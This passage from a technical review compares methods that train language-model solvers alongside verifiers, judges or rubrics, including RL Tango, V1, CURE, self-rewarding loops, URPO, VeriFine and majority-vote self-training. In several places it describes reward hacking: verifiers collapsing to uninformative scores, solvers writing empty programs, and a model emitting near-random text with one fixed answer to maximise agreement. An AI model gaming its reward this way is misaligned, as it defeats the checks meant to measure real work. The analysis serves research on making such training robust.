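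The paper's appendix gives an example of the verifier's step marks. The problem asks how many whole numbers n make √((log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3)) real, with logarithms to base 10. The right answer is 901, since n can be 1 or any whole number from 100 to 999. The solver wrote 17 steps and answered 1,000. The verifier accepted the first ten steps, faulted the remaining seven and rejected the solution.

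The verifier's verdict is right, and several of the faults it found are real. But it marked one step as wrong because "n must be an integer", when the interval was a range for log n, not n. It also gave the correct count as 899, which leaves out 1 and 100. The response still earns full reward, because only the verdict is checked against the answer key. The verifier's marks on individual steps can still help the solver if they are right more often than not, but the training has no direct way to correct the wrong ones.

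### Freezing one of the two models

The experiment most directly relevant to co-evolution uses a much simpler task. The solver gets a list of words and joins their last letters, one word per step, so a program can check every step as well as the result. The team used Qwen2.5-1.5B for both roles and first trained each for a few dozen updates to follow the format. They then compared four conditions: Tango, plain GRPO, Tango with the solver frozen, and Tango with the verifier frozen.

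Joint training produced the best solver. The verifier's verdicts and step marks also kept improving, even though only the verdicts earned reward. This is the paper's best evidence that rewarding verdicts can improve step marks.

When the solver was frozen, the verifier improved at first and then levelled off. *RL Tango* concludes that a verifier needs an improving solver to supply new and more varied reasoning. That is plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because each verifier judged its own solver's solutions. The curves show F1, a score that combines the share of correct solutions a verifier accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the team computed F1 in the usual way, it rises when the solver improves, even if the verifier doesn't. A verifier that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.33 when 20% of the solutions are correct and 0.89 when 80% are. Testing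 both verifiers on the same solutions would have shown which had learned more.

When the verifier was frozen, the solver made no progress for about 20 updates. It then started to improve, but finished below the solver trained with plain GRPO and no verifier, so training with inaccurate step marks was worse than training without any.

The solver probably failed to catch up partly because the learning rate decreased over time. The frozen verifier misled the solver during its largest updates, and later updates were too small to make up for it. The verifier was also a 1.5B model that had learned little beyond the required format. The result shows that a poor verifier does damage if nobody improves it, but not that a good verifier has to keep changing. To test that, the team could have frozen the verifier at the end of joint training and used it to train a new solver from the start. If the new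 solver did as well as the jointly trained one, the benefit would come from having a good verifier, however it was made.

All the Tango runs are also limited by the weight α, which falls exponentially to 0.001, starting from 0.1 with GRPO and RLOO and from 0.5 with REINFORCE++. By the end, the answer key determines 99.9% of the mixture. With GRPO, if the decline spans all 200 updates, α halves about every 30 updates and reaches 0.01 at the halfway point. The paper justifies the decline by saying that step marks are most useful early on, when the solver is still exploring, and that a low weight later reduces the risk of reward hacking.

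This is sensible engineering, but it means that the solver and verifier strongly influence each other only at the beginning. Later, the verifier still learns from the solver's new solutions but hardly affects the solver. The nine-point gain is therefore evidence that a co-trained verifier helps guide the solver early in training. The experiment does not test prolonged training against such a verifier, when reward hacking would be most likely. For the same reason, it provides little evidence for or against the paper's argument that sampled, written verdicts are harder to exploit than the fixed scores of a conventional reward model.

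### Judging pairs of programs

*V1* trains one network, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write programs and to compare them, using 24,000 problems that come with tests. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The network then reads two of its own programs for the same problem and rates each from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The target rating is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. A rating within 0.2 of its target scores 1 minus its distance from the target, and any other rating scores 0. The reward is the average of the two scores. If the network rates a right program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3, the scores are 0.9 and 0, and the reward is 0.45.

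The team added the 0.2 limit because without it the verifier learned to give every program a middling score, a collapse they call the "safe bet". A rating of 0.5 would always earn 0.5, whether or not the program was correct. A verifier that can tell right from wrong 60% of the time would average 0.6 by committing to one or the other, but that advantage is small and the rewards vary much more. With the limit, a rating of 0.5 earns nothing. In a variant that rated programs one at a time, leaving out the limit also made the network worse at writing programs, which is a risk when the solver and verifier share weights.

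The team also describes an "empty solution loop". If the verifier practises on pairs of wrong programs, the solver can start writing empty or obviously broken ones, which the verifier easily identifies for a high reward. To prevent this, the team uses only pairs with at least one right program. It is not obvious how the loop would arise, because as the paper describes the training, the verifier's reward affects only the text of the verdict and not the program being judged. The solver would have to get worse through the shared weights. Using only these pairs also means that the verifier gets no practice on problems that the solver always gets wrong.

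*V1* controls for the amount of sampling better than *RL Tango* does. Each run had eight samples per problem. The ordinary solver used all eight to write programs, while the joint run used four for programs and four for comparisons. Training the ordinary solver for longer with fewer samples per problem did not improve it. The jointly trained model still scored higher on single attempts, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, a set of 165 competition problems.

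Part of that difference may come from answer length. Training made all the models write more, and the ordinary solver hit the length limit particularly often. The team therefore let every model continue for another 2,000 tokens and told any model that was still thinking to answer immediately. A model that often has to break off its reasoning is at a disadvantage even if it reasons just as well. Chen and colleagues' solvers had a similar problem, writing far longer answers than the models that had practised judging.

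Training the network to compare pairs of programs worked better than training it to rate them individually. With 16 candidates per problem on the older LiveCodeBench set, the network trained on pairs reached 53.9% after choosing its own best program, compared with 47.4% for the one trained on individual ratings. On CodeContests, it also scored about six points higher without any selection. The headline comparison therefore overstates how much of the gain comes from joint training alone, since some of it comes from judging programs in pairs.

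*V1* directly tests one half of the co-evolution idea, that a verifier learns more from the solver's latest work, by comparing fresh and old judging exercises. The fresh ones led to higher accuracy, but *V1* measured accuracy after each network had selected its preferred program, so the difference could come from better judging, better programs, or both.

*V1* rewards the solver using only the tests, not the verifier's ratings. As in Chen and colleagues' alternating runs, learning to judge can therefore help solving only through the shared weights.

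### A verifier that writes tests

A verifier for code can also write a test instead of giving a verdict. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the LLaVA-Critic-R1 team) describes CURE, in which one network writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. Each test consists of an input and the expected output. Writing a test can be much easier than solving the problem, because the network only has to work out one example of its choice. It can then pick the program that passes the most of its own tests.

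A test can be correct but fail to expose a fault, or its expected output can be wrong. Suppose a program meant to count a number's divisors multiplies the exponents in its prime factorization without first adding one to each. A test with input 72 and expected output 12 exposes the fault, because the program returns 6. A test with input 1 and expected output 1 is correct but useless here, because the faulty program also passes it. A test with input 72 and expected output 6 is wrong, so every correct program fails it and the faulty one passes.

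Wang and colleagues derive the tester's reward from the chance that a right program passes more tests than a wrong one. Let c be the share of generated tests that are correct. Let e₁ be the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and e₀ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. They assume that right programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. On a single test, the right program then gains a point on the wrong one with probability c(1 − e₁) and loses a point with probability (1 − c)e₀. The expected lead per test is

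μ = c(1 − e₁) − (1 − c)e₀

If μ is positive, the right program's chance of winning with m tests is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), which approaches 1 as m grows.

Suppose 70% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 36.5% of the correct tests and 9.1% of the incorrect ones. Then μ is about 0.42. With 16 tests, the formula's lower bound on the right program's chance of winning is only 29%, but the actual chance under the same assumptions is above 99%. The assumptions are optimistic, though, because they give every wrong program the same pass rates, whereas a program with one subtle fault will pass nearly every test.

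The network can't observe μ for a single test, but it can be estimated from the 16 programs. The dataset's own tests decide which of the programs are right. If a generated test passes all the right programs, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If it fails even one right program, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass. With six right programs and ten wrong ones, the three tests might score as follows:

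| Generated test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 72, output 12 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | +8 |
| Input 1, output 1 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Input 72, output 6 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | −7 |

A simpler reward, which gives 1 to every test that all the right programs pass, would score the first two tests equally. When Wang and colleagues tried it, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones. The derived reward lowered these rates to 36.5% and 9.1%, a real but modest improvement.

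The rule fails when none of the 16 programs is right. The test with the highest reward is then one that no program passes, and a test with a nonsensical expected output easily meets that condition. Unless training skips problems the coder cannot solve, it teaches the tester to write invalid tests.

The paper stresses that CURE needs no correct programs to learn from. It does need correct tests, which come with the 4,500 training problems, so truth enters from outside as much as it does in *V1*. The table shows averages over five programming benchmarks before and after training:

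| Model | Tests that are correct | Programs right on one attempt | Best of 16 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 → 60.0 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 36.5 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 → 82.9 | 35.8 → 42.1 | 45.2 → 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 → 78.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 | 69.0 → 70.8 |

The tester improved far more than the coder. Better formatting explains only a minority of the tester's improvement, since 9% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's tests were originally unreadable. For Qwen3-4B, which had only 50 updates compared with 350 for the others, the share of correct tests rose by 26 points while the best of 16 programs improved by less than two points. Correct tests evidently don't help much when they miss the mistakes a coder still makes.

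One experiment separated the tester from its coder by pairing it with other companies' models. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the experiment chose among them using either GPT-4o-mini's own tests or those of the trained Qwen3-4B model. Average accuracy was 48.3% with GPT-4o-mini's tests and 53.8% with the Qwen model's. For the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the difference was only 1.8 points. The tester had never trained on either model's programs, so it had learned more than the habits of its own coder.

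During the loop, the coder's reward comes only from the dataset's tests, as the solver's does in *V1*. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues instead froze the trained Qwen3-4B tester and used its tests as the only reward for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for 150 updates. The coder improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests.

In *RL Tango*, by contrast, a frozen verifier made the solver worse. The results most likely differ because the verifiers differed in quality. Tango's frozen verifier had learned little but the format, while this tester had already been through the loop, and a program has to run correctly to pass its tests, so persuasive writing doesn't help. If so, a verifier that is good enough to begin with may not have to change along with the solver, at least over 150 updates. But the tester also comes from a model that is much better at programming than the one it trained.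 Qwen3-4B, the tester's starting model, solves about 63% of the benchmark problems on one attempt, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves about 36%. The run may therefore show a strong model training a weaker one, which is easier than two equally strong models improving each other.

### What updates the verifier

Three other systems use known answers to update a verifier. PRIME, an earlier method that *RL Tango* uses as a baseline, also gives the solver a reward for each step. Its verifier learns by supervised training on the solver's latest solutions, labelled by whether the final answer is correct. It computes step rewards from probabilities instead of writing out a judgement. *Cooper* (2025) updates the solver and a separate reward model in the same training step. According to Liu and colleagues, whose own system is SPARK, *Cooper*'s reward model learns from preference data generated by an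 external assistant. SPARK avoids the assistant by turning the solver's scored answers into exercises that train the same network to judge answers.

| System | What updates the verifier | Verifier's part in the solver's reward | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Solutions from earlier rounds, labelled from the key | Large, combined with correctness | No |
| PRIME | Current solutions, labelled from the key | Step rewards | No |
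| *RL Tango* | Whether its verdicts match the key | Step rewards, fading to almost nothing | No |
| *Cooper* | Preference data from an external assistant | All of it, with the right answer in view | No |
| SPARK | Exercises made from answers scored against the key | None | Yes |
| *V1* | Whether its ratings match test results | None | Yes |
| CURE | Whether its tests separate right programs from wrong ones | None in the loop | Yes |

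In the three systems with shared weights, the solver's reward does not depend on the verifier, so their training loops, like Chen and colleagues' alternating runs, do not test whether a better verifier gives better rewards. The systems with separate models do test this, but in all of them the answer key still limits the harm a bad verdict can do.

*RL Tango* and PRIME allow the closest comparison, since they share a base model and training data. In the Tango team's own tests, their solver averaged 49.5% on the five maths benchmarks after 300 updates, and PRIME's averaged 44.8%. The team attributes the lead to training the verifier with reinforcement learning, which it says produces better reasoning than supervised training. But most of the difference comes from AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, where it amounts to seven problems out of 70. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, Tango is ahead by two points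 or less. Both methods update the verifier throughout training, so the results compare two ways of training it and don't show whether updating it is better than keeping it fixed. The gap is wider on ProcessBench, where Tango's verifier scored 43.9 and the PRIME team's scored 35.1.

*Cooper* gives the verifier the most control over the reward. Its reward model scores each solution after reading the problem, the solution and the correct answer, and the solver trains on that score alone. Because the reward model sees the correct answer, it mainly has to recognise whether two answers are the same, perhaps in different notation. This is much easier than finding a mistake without the answer, and it gets little harder as the solver improves. The solver can still exploit errors in the comparison, which is a good reason to keep updating the reward model. But in a loop that starts without an answer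 key, the verifier would have to find mistakes unaided from the beginning.

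## Loops in which a model judges the quality of its own answers

For open-ended work such as an apology letter or a travel plan, a verifier can learn from preference labels, as LLaVA-Critic-R1 did, or apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Good labels are expensive, so several teams have let a model grade its own answers and train on the grades. If the grades are wrong, nothing inside the loop corrects them. Researchers face the same problem when they test the trained model. In most of these studies, another language model grades the answers, and it may share the trained judge's biases.

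### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set the pattern for later work. They first taught Llama 2 70B both roles by imitation, using 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 judging exercises. To make the exercises, they had a model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept its gradings only when the order matched the human one. After this stage, no new human judgements entered the loop. Each round then had five steps:

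1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, giving up to five points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity, and the team averages the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair, unless they are tied.
5. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

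If four apology letters get average scores of 3.0, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3, the model learns to prefer the letter that scored 4.3 to the one that scored 3.0. The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

The paper counts the imitation stage as the first of its three iterations, so the model went through only two rounds of self-reward. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo:

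| Stage | Win rate | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of answers and judging | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Answering and judging both improved, but most of the gain in judging came from the human rankings. A model that had imitated only the answers agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding judging exercises based on the human rankings raised agreement to 78.7%, and two self-rewarding rounds raised it to 81.7%. Those rounds included no new judging exercises, so the last 3 points must have come from training on answers, through the shared weights. Learning to judge did not improve the answers at the imitation stage. Models trained with and without the judging exercises each won about 31% of their direct comparisons,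 and the rest were ties.

The doubling of the win rate is harder to interpret, because the answers also more than doubled in length and language models tend to give long answers higher grades. Yuan and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts by comparing answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and found the same trend. This supports the verdicts, although the researchers were evaluating their own method and people can favour long answers too. On tests with answer keys, accuracy fell slightly over the two rounds, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions. They conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, much as sharpening does. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods do poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers.

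### Training the judge on its own judgements

In Yuan's loop, the model never gets a reward for judging well. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, argues that such a loop will soon stall or the solver will learn to exploit the judge. It therefore adds a third role, the meta-judge, which compares judgements. One network, initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays all three roles.

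In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times. To train the judge, the team picks the answer with the most varied scores for each prompt. The meta-judge then compares that answer's judgements two at a time, in both orders, and the results give each judgement an Elo rating. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements become a DPO pair. Suppose one judgement scores an apology letter 5 for its warm tone, and another scores it 3 because the letter never says what the sender did wrong. A good meta-judge would prefer the second judgement, but the loop has no outside label to check whether it does.

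The team compared this method with ordinary self-rewarding over four rounds. The win rates are again GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval 2.0, now with a statistical correction for length. The last two columns give each judge's agreement with human rankings of 580 answers:

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
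| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The meta-rewarding model gave better answers in every round, but its judge agreed with people about as often at the end as at the start. Agreement peaked after round two, the last round in which the team trained the judge. The paper suggests that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers and so did worse on the human-written ones in this test.

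Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't clearly explain the better answers either. When each final judge chose the best and worst of the original Llama model's answers, GPT-4 agreed with 64.4% of the self-rewarding judge's choices and 64.5% of the meta-rewarding judge's. On a separate set of 170 pairs, the meta-rewarding judge led by 4.5 percentage points, or about eight pairs. The two loops also used different length-control settings in some rounds, including the last, where the gap in win rates was widest. These tests don't show that better judging produced the better answers, though the extra training may have helped in some way they miss.

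The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. It chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the judgement that came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. The judge learned from these choices, and the average score it gave a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. According to the paper, the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in the third round.

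### Why the gains fade

The studies of self-rewarding loops run for only two to four rounds, and in some the gains already level off. In the comparison above, ordinary self-rewarding gained 4.5 points in the third round and 0.6 in the fourth. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts that GPT-4 also grades, fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, a change within the margin of error.

One reason is that the best and worst answers become alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini grade the training pairs and found that the gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds. The DPO update shows why this matters:

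update ∝ (1 − σ(r̂)) × (∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected))

Here r̂ measures how far the model has already moved towards the preferred answer, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Each ∇ term is the change in weights that would make one of the answers more likely. If the two answers are nearly identical, the changes nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two terms is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers. The constant depends on the pair, so the theorem shows that the model learns nothing from identical answers, but it can't be used to predict when a real loop will stall.

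Their remedy is to take rejected answers from the original model whenever its worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. They also train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and use its answers as the preferred ones if they score higher. With Llama-3.1-8B, two rounds of this method reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with about the same computation. However, the judge used in training first learned from gradings that GPT-4o had helped to produce, and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval 2.0. A preference shared by the GPT-4 models could therefore raise both the training reward and the final score.

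Dropping the rejected answers did not help. When the team fine-tuned a model only on its highest-rated answers, the model's length-corrected win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% in two rounds, then fell to 6.6% by the fourth.

Longer answers can also raise the reward without being better. The Meta-Rewarding team limits this by using length to choose among answers with similar scores. Suppose the best of seven answers scores 4.8, the worst scores 3.8, and the tolerance is 40% of the difference. The preferred answer is then the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2. The team had to raise the tolerance over the rounds to keep answers from getting longer.

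The same experiments show that the final grader is also biased towards longer answers. In the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding, stronger length control cut the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The uncorrected win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-corrected rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. A loop that has learned to write overlong answers can therefore get a higher uncorrected win rate because of that fault.

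A judge may also favour text that resembles its own writing, a bias known as self-preference. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that accurate rewards are harder to ensure when the same model writes and grades the answers. If one model writes all the candidates, this bias cannot favour one model over another, but it can favour the most typical answer. It could do more harm in Wang's temporal method, where the current model grades its own answers alongside those of the original model and could mark the older ones down just for being unfamiliar. GPT-4's self-preference should work against the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where they compete with GPT-4 Turbo, unless they have learned to write like it.

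The judge may also fail to improve. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two preference signals from the same network, Mistral-7B: its written grades, and how much more likely DPO had made each answer. Over three rounds, the signals disagreed on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new answer pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

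On pairs from the previous round, the second signal should mostly match the grades the model had just trained on, but it disagreed with the current judge on 48–50% of them. The current judge may have graded nearly half of the pairs differently from its predecessor. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either the earlier grades were wrong or the judge had not improved, since nothing trained it directly. They added a penalty for disagreement and trained the solver only on pairs where both signals agreed, although this can't remove a bias that both signals share. They report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate, with GPT-4 as grader.

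*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for repeated rounds, but its reward is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, not a written grade. The guarantees therefore apply to sharpening and do not establish whether a model's judgements of quality stay reliable.

### One model as player and referee

URPO, the system that Lu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, keeps outside labels in the loop throughout. One network is both the "player" that answers and the "referee" that grades. Its main mix has equal parts of three kinds of data:

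- Maths and programming problems with known answers, from a pool of about 119,000, train the player.
- Preference rankings from five public datasets, which include both human and AI judgements, train the referee.
- Open-ended prompts, from a pool of 180,000, train the player on the referee's scores.

The referee's reward for a ranking is Kendall's tau, which is the number of answer pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If the referee ranks four answers and gets five of the six pairs right, its reward is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

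Training includes the open-ended prompts only after 100 steps, so that the model has some practice at judging before its scores serve as rewards. The model then writes eight answers to a prompt and scores all eight in a single response, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. Since GRPO subtracts the group's average, adding a point to every score has no effect on training. This removes the incentive for general leniency, a risk that *Soft-SVeRL* raises, but the model can still earn higher rewards from any feature it wrongly favours when scoring, such as length.

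Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO guided by a separate, frozen reward model that writes out its scores in the same way. GPT-4o graded the AlpacaEval answers, and answer keys determined the maths scores, which average six tests:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, frozen judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Maths, frozen judge | Maths, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
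| Qwen2.5-7B after instruction training | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra reasoning training | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

Scores on open-ended prompts improved in all four cases, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The improvement in maths is less consistent. The paper emphasises a 36% relative gain on two years of AIME problems, from 12.1% to 16.5%, but with Qwen3-8B the frozen judge did slightly better on the same problems. On AlpacaEval, URPO added only about three points to the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's score of 41.6. Training collapsed with the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, and the team switched to a version that another group had prepared with reasoning data.

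The ablations, which change the proportions of the three kinds of data, clarify what the referee learned from. RewardBench tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers:

| Preferences : problems : open-ended prompts | AlpacaEval | Maths | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 44.8 | 35.7 | not reported |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | not reported | not reported | 62.4 |

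Without preference data, the referee scored only 62.4, compared with 57.2 for the untrained model, so grading its own answers evidently did not teach it to judge well. The paper's main result for the referee, 85.2 against 83.6 for the frozen reward model, comes from the training mix with no open-ended prompts, in which the model never trained on its own grades. This result is therefore evidence that solving problems with known answers improves judging, but not that the self-grading loop does.

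URPO also differs from the frozen-judge runs in more than one way, because its referee keeps learning and its player shares weights with a network being trained on preference data. An experiment could freeze a copy of the referee after the first 100 steps and continue all other training as before, which would separate the two effects.

### Changing the criteria instead of the model

By late 2026, several teams were updating the rubric that the judge applies. A rubric for apology letters might include the criterion that the letter names the offence. If every letter in a group does, the criterion no longer distinguishes between them. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes this problem and the opposite one, in which criteria are so demanding that no answer meets them. It notes that both leave little to learn from. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a model to write new rubrics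 as the solver changes.

These loops do not always update the judge. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the criteria change, but a fixed language model decides whether an answer meets them. *EvoRS* (2026) observes that methods with changing rubrics generally keep the same procedure for turning criteria into a reward. A new criterion can direct a fixed judge to a neglected fault, but the judge must still be able to recognise it.

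### VeriFine

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFINE*, revise both the rubric and the judge, with human help. Their main task is driving. The solver, a model with 8 billion parameters, sees camera images and an instruction, writes out its reasoning and plans a path. The judge answers five yes-or-no questions:

- Does the action match the instruction?
- Is it safe?
- Does the reasoning refer to things that are visible?
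- Does it mention everything relevant?
- Does it explain correctly how these things bear on the action?

The first two answers determine 60% of the score and the other three determine 40%. If the solver rightly stops for a pedestrian but doesn't mention a cyclist, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.87. If the action does not match the instruction, the solver loses the first 60%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 applies the rubric as a teacher but takes about 21 seconds per example. The team therefore trains a small model to imitate it in 0.07 seconds, and that model supplies the rewards. The small model also helps choose 25,000 training examples from a pool of 400,000, favoring situations the solver handles badly.

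When progress stalls, experts score a selection of the latest solver's outputs. An AI agent rewrites the rubric to bring the teacher closer to those scores and returns the remaining disagreements to the experts, who may correct the rubric or their own scores. The small judge then learns from the revised teacher. Unlike the self-rewarding loops, this process uses expert judgment from outside the loop in every round.

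The solver in each round starts again from the same base model and trains for the same 2,700 steps on the same number of examples. If it instead continued from the previous round's weights, a higher score might only reflect longer training. With equal starts and budgets, the improvement must come from the supervision, meaning the judge and the examples it helped to choose. Zhou and colleagues also trained solvers on randomly chosen examples with each round's judge, which separates the two:

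| Judge | Reasoning score, random examples | Reasoning score, chosen examples | Path error, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.6 | 60.6 | 2.14 m |
| Round 1 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 2.18 m |
| Round 2 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 2.14 m |
| Round 3 | 68.5 | 71.6 | 2.12 m |

With random examples, replacing the first judge with the third raised the score by 9.8 points, which is some of the clearest evidence in this literature that a better judge gives better rewards. The first judge made the solver worse than the base model unless the judge also chose the examples. Letting the judge choose examples added 8.6 points in the first round but only 3.1 in the third, and the total gain per round also shrank.

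The solver's new outputs also exposed weaknesses in the judge. The first judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on ordinary driving scenes, but at only 0.07 on difficult scenes from the updated solver. The second judge reached 0.74 on the difficult scenes. The contrast probably overstates the first judge's decline, because the team looked for cases where the judge and humans disagreed.

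Restarting the solver also limits what the experiment can show. The rubric, the judge and the choice of examples improve from round to round, but the solver loses what it learned. A solver that trained continuously might gain more, or might have more time to find the judge's weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment with helpful and sneaky solvers has the same limitation.

The reasoning scores in the table come from a separate judge that stayed fixed throughout and compared each output with expert-checked reasoning. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.82. But it was trained on rubric scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so it may share some preferences with the judge that supplied the rewards. The total gain was 11.1 points under the fixed judge and 15.1 under the final reward judge, as one would expect, because the last solver was trained on that reward judge's scores.

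The path error measures the distance from the route a human driver took, so it does not depend on any judge. It rose in the first round, and by the third it was only about 1% lower than the base model's. This does not refute the gain in reasoning, because the training did not reward accurate paths and a safe driver could often have taken another route. But it does suggest that the solver improved much more at explaining its driving than at driving like a person.

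In one test of judges from different rounds, a separate solver wrote six candidates for each of 401 driving scenes, and people rated the candidates that each judge selected. The final judge's selections averaged 78.6 out of 100, higher than the second-round judge's. The team did not have people compare solvers from different rounds in this way.

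## Loops that start from the model's agreement with itself

When a problem has a definite answer, such as a number, a model can supply a label without writing a judgement at all. It answers the problem many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. This often works because mistakes tend to scatter, while correct solutions all arrive at the same answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, made this vote the only reward in a reinforcement-learning loop. Each update has three steps:

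1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, a program counts the final answers and makes the most common one the pseudo-label.
3. Answers that match the pseudo-label earn 1, all others earn 0, and the model updates on these rewards.

The vote takes the place of a verifier. It changes during training only because the solver does.

### Early gains and late collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, each run roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy. With the MATH training set and with old AIME problems, training on the vote worked about as well as training on an answer key. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the two methods gave similar accuracy at first. Accuracy with the vote then peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three quarters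 of what the key eventually produced, and fell.

The early gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because in Shao and colleagues' experiments with the same model, rewarding the untrained model's majority answer gained only about six points more than rewarding answers by coin toss.

The decline on DAPO came with a sudden jump in the reward. By then, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. A model that answers 12 to everything always agrees with itself and so earns the maximum reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the training objective, so longer training should lead to it if it is easier to learn than mathematics.

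### How a wrong answer wins the vote

Individual problems can go wrong long before the whole model does. Suppose a model answers the question of how many divisors 72 has 16 times per round. The right answer is 12, but 6 is a common mistake:

| Round | Votes for 6 | Votes for 12 | Other votes | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.63 | 25% |
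| 3 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 6% |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

In the first round, the seven answers of 6 receive the reward and the five correct answers receive nothing, so training makes 6 more common. The larger majority in the next round then looks like stronger evidence for 6, although it exists only because of the first vote. By round four all the rewards are equal, so the model can't learn anything more from this problem, including that 6 is wrong.

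A wrong label does less harm when the answers are scattered. If only three of 16 answers agree and none is right, training wrongly rewards those three but correctly withholds the reward from the other 13, so 81% of the rewards are right. This protection disappears as the answers converge. *CoVerRL* measured the effect in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), an earlier majority-vote training method, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed at about 70%. If all the answers to every problem agreed, the two shares would be equal.

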